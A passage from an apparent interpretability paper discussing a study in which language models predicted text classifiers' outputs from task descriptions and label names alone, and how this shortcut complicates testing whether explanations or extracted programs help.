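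A language model may also predict another model's answers without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there. Adding explanations changed their scores only slightly.

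Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The best explanation then just matched each label to its name and gave no information about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues did not test programs, but a language model that reads an extracted program could take the same shortcuts. To check whether the program helps, researchers could compare the language model's predictions with and without it, using many cases where the network makes mistakes that a reader would not expect.
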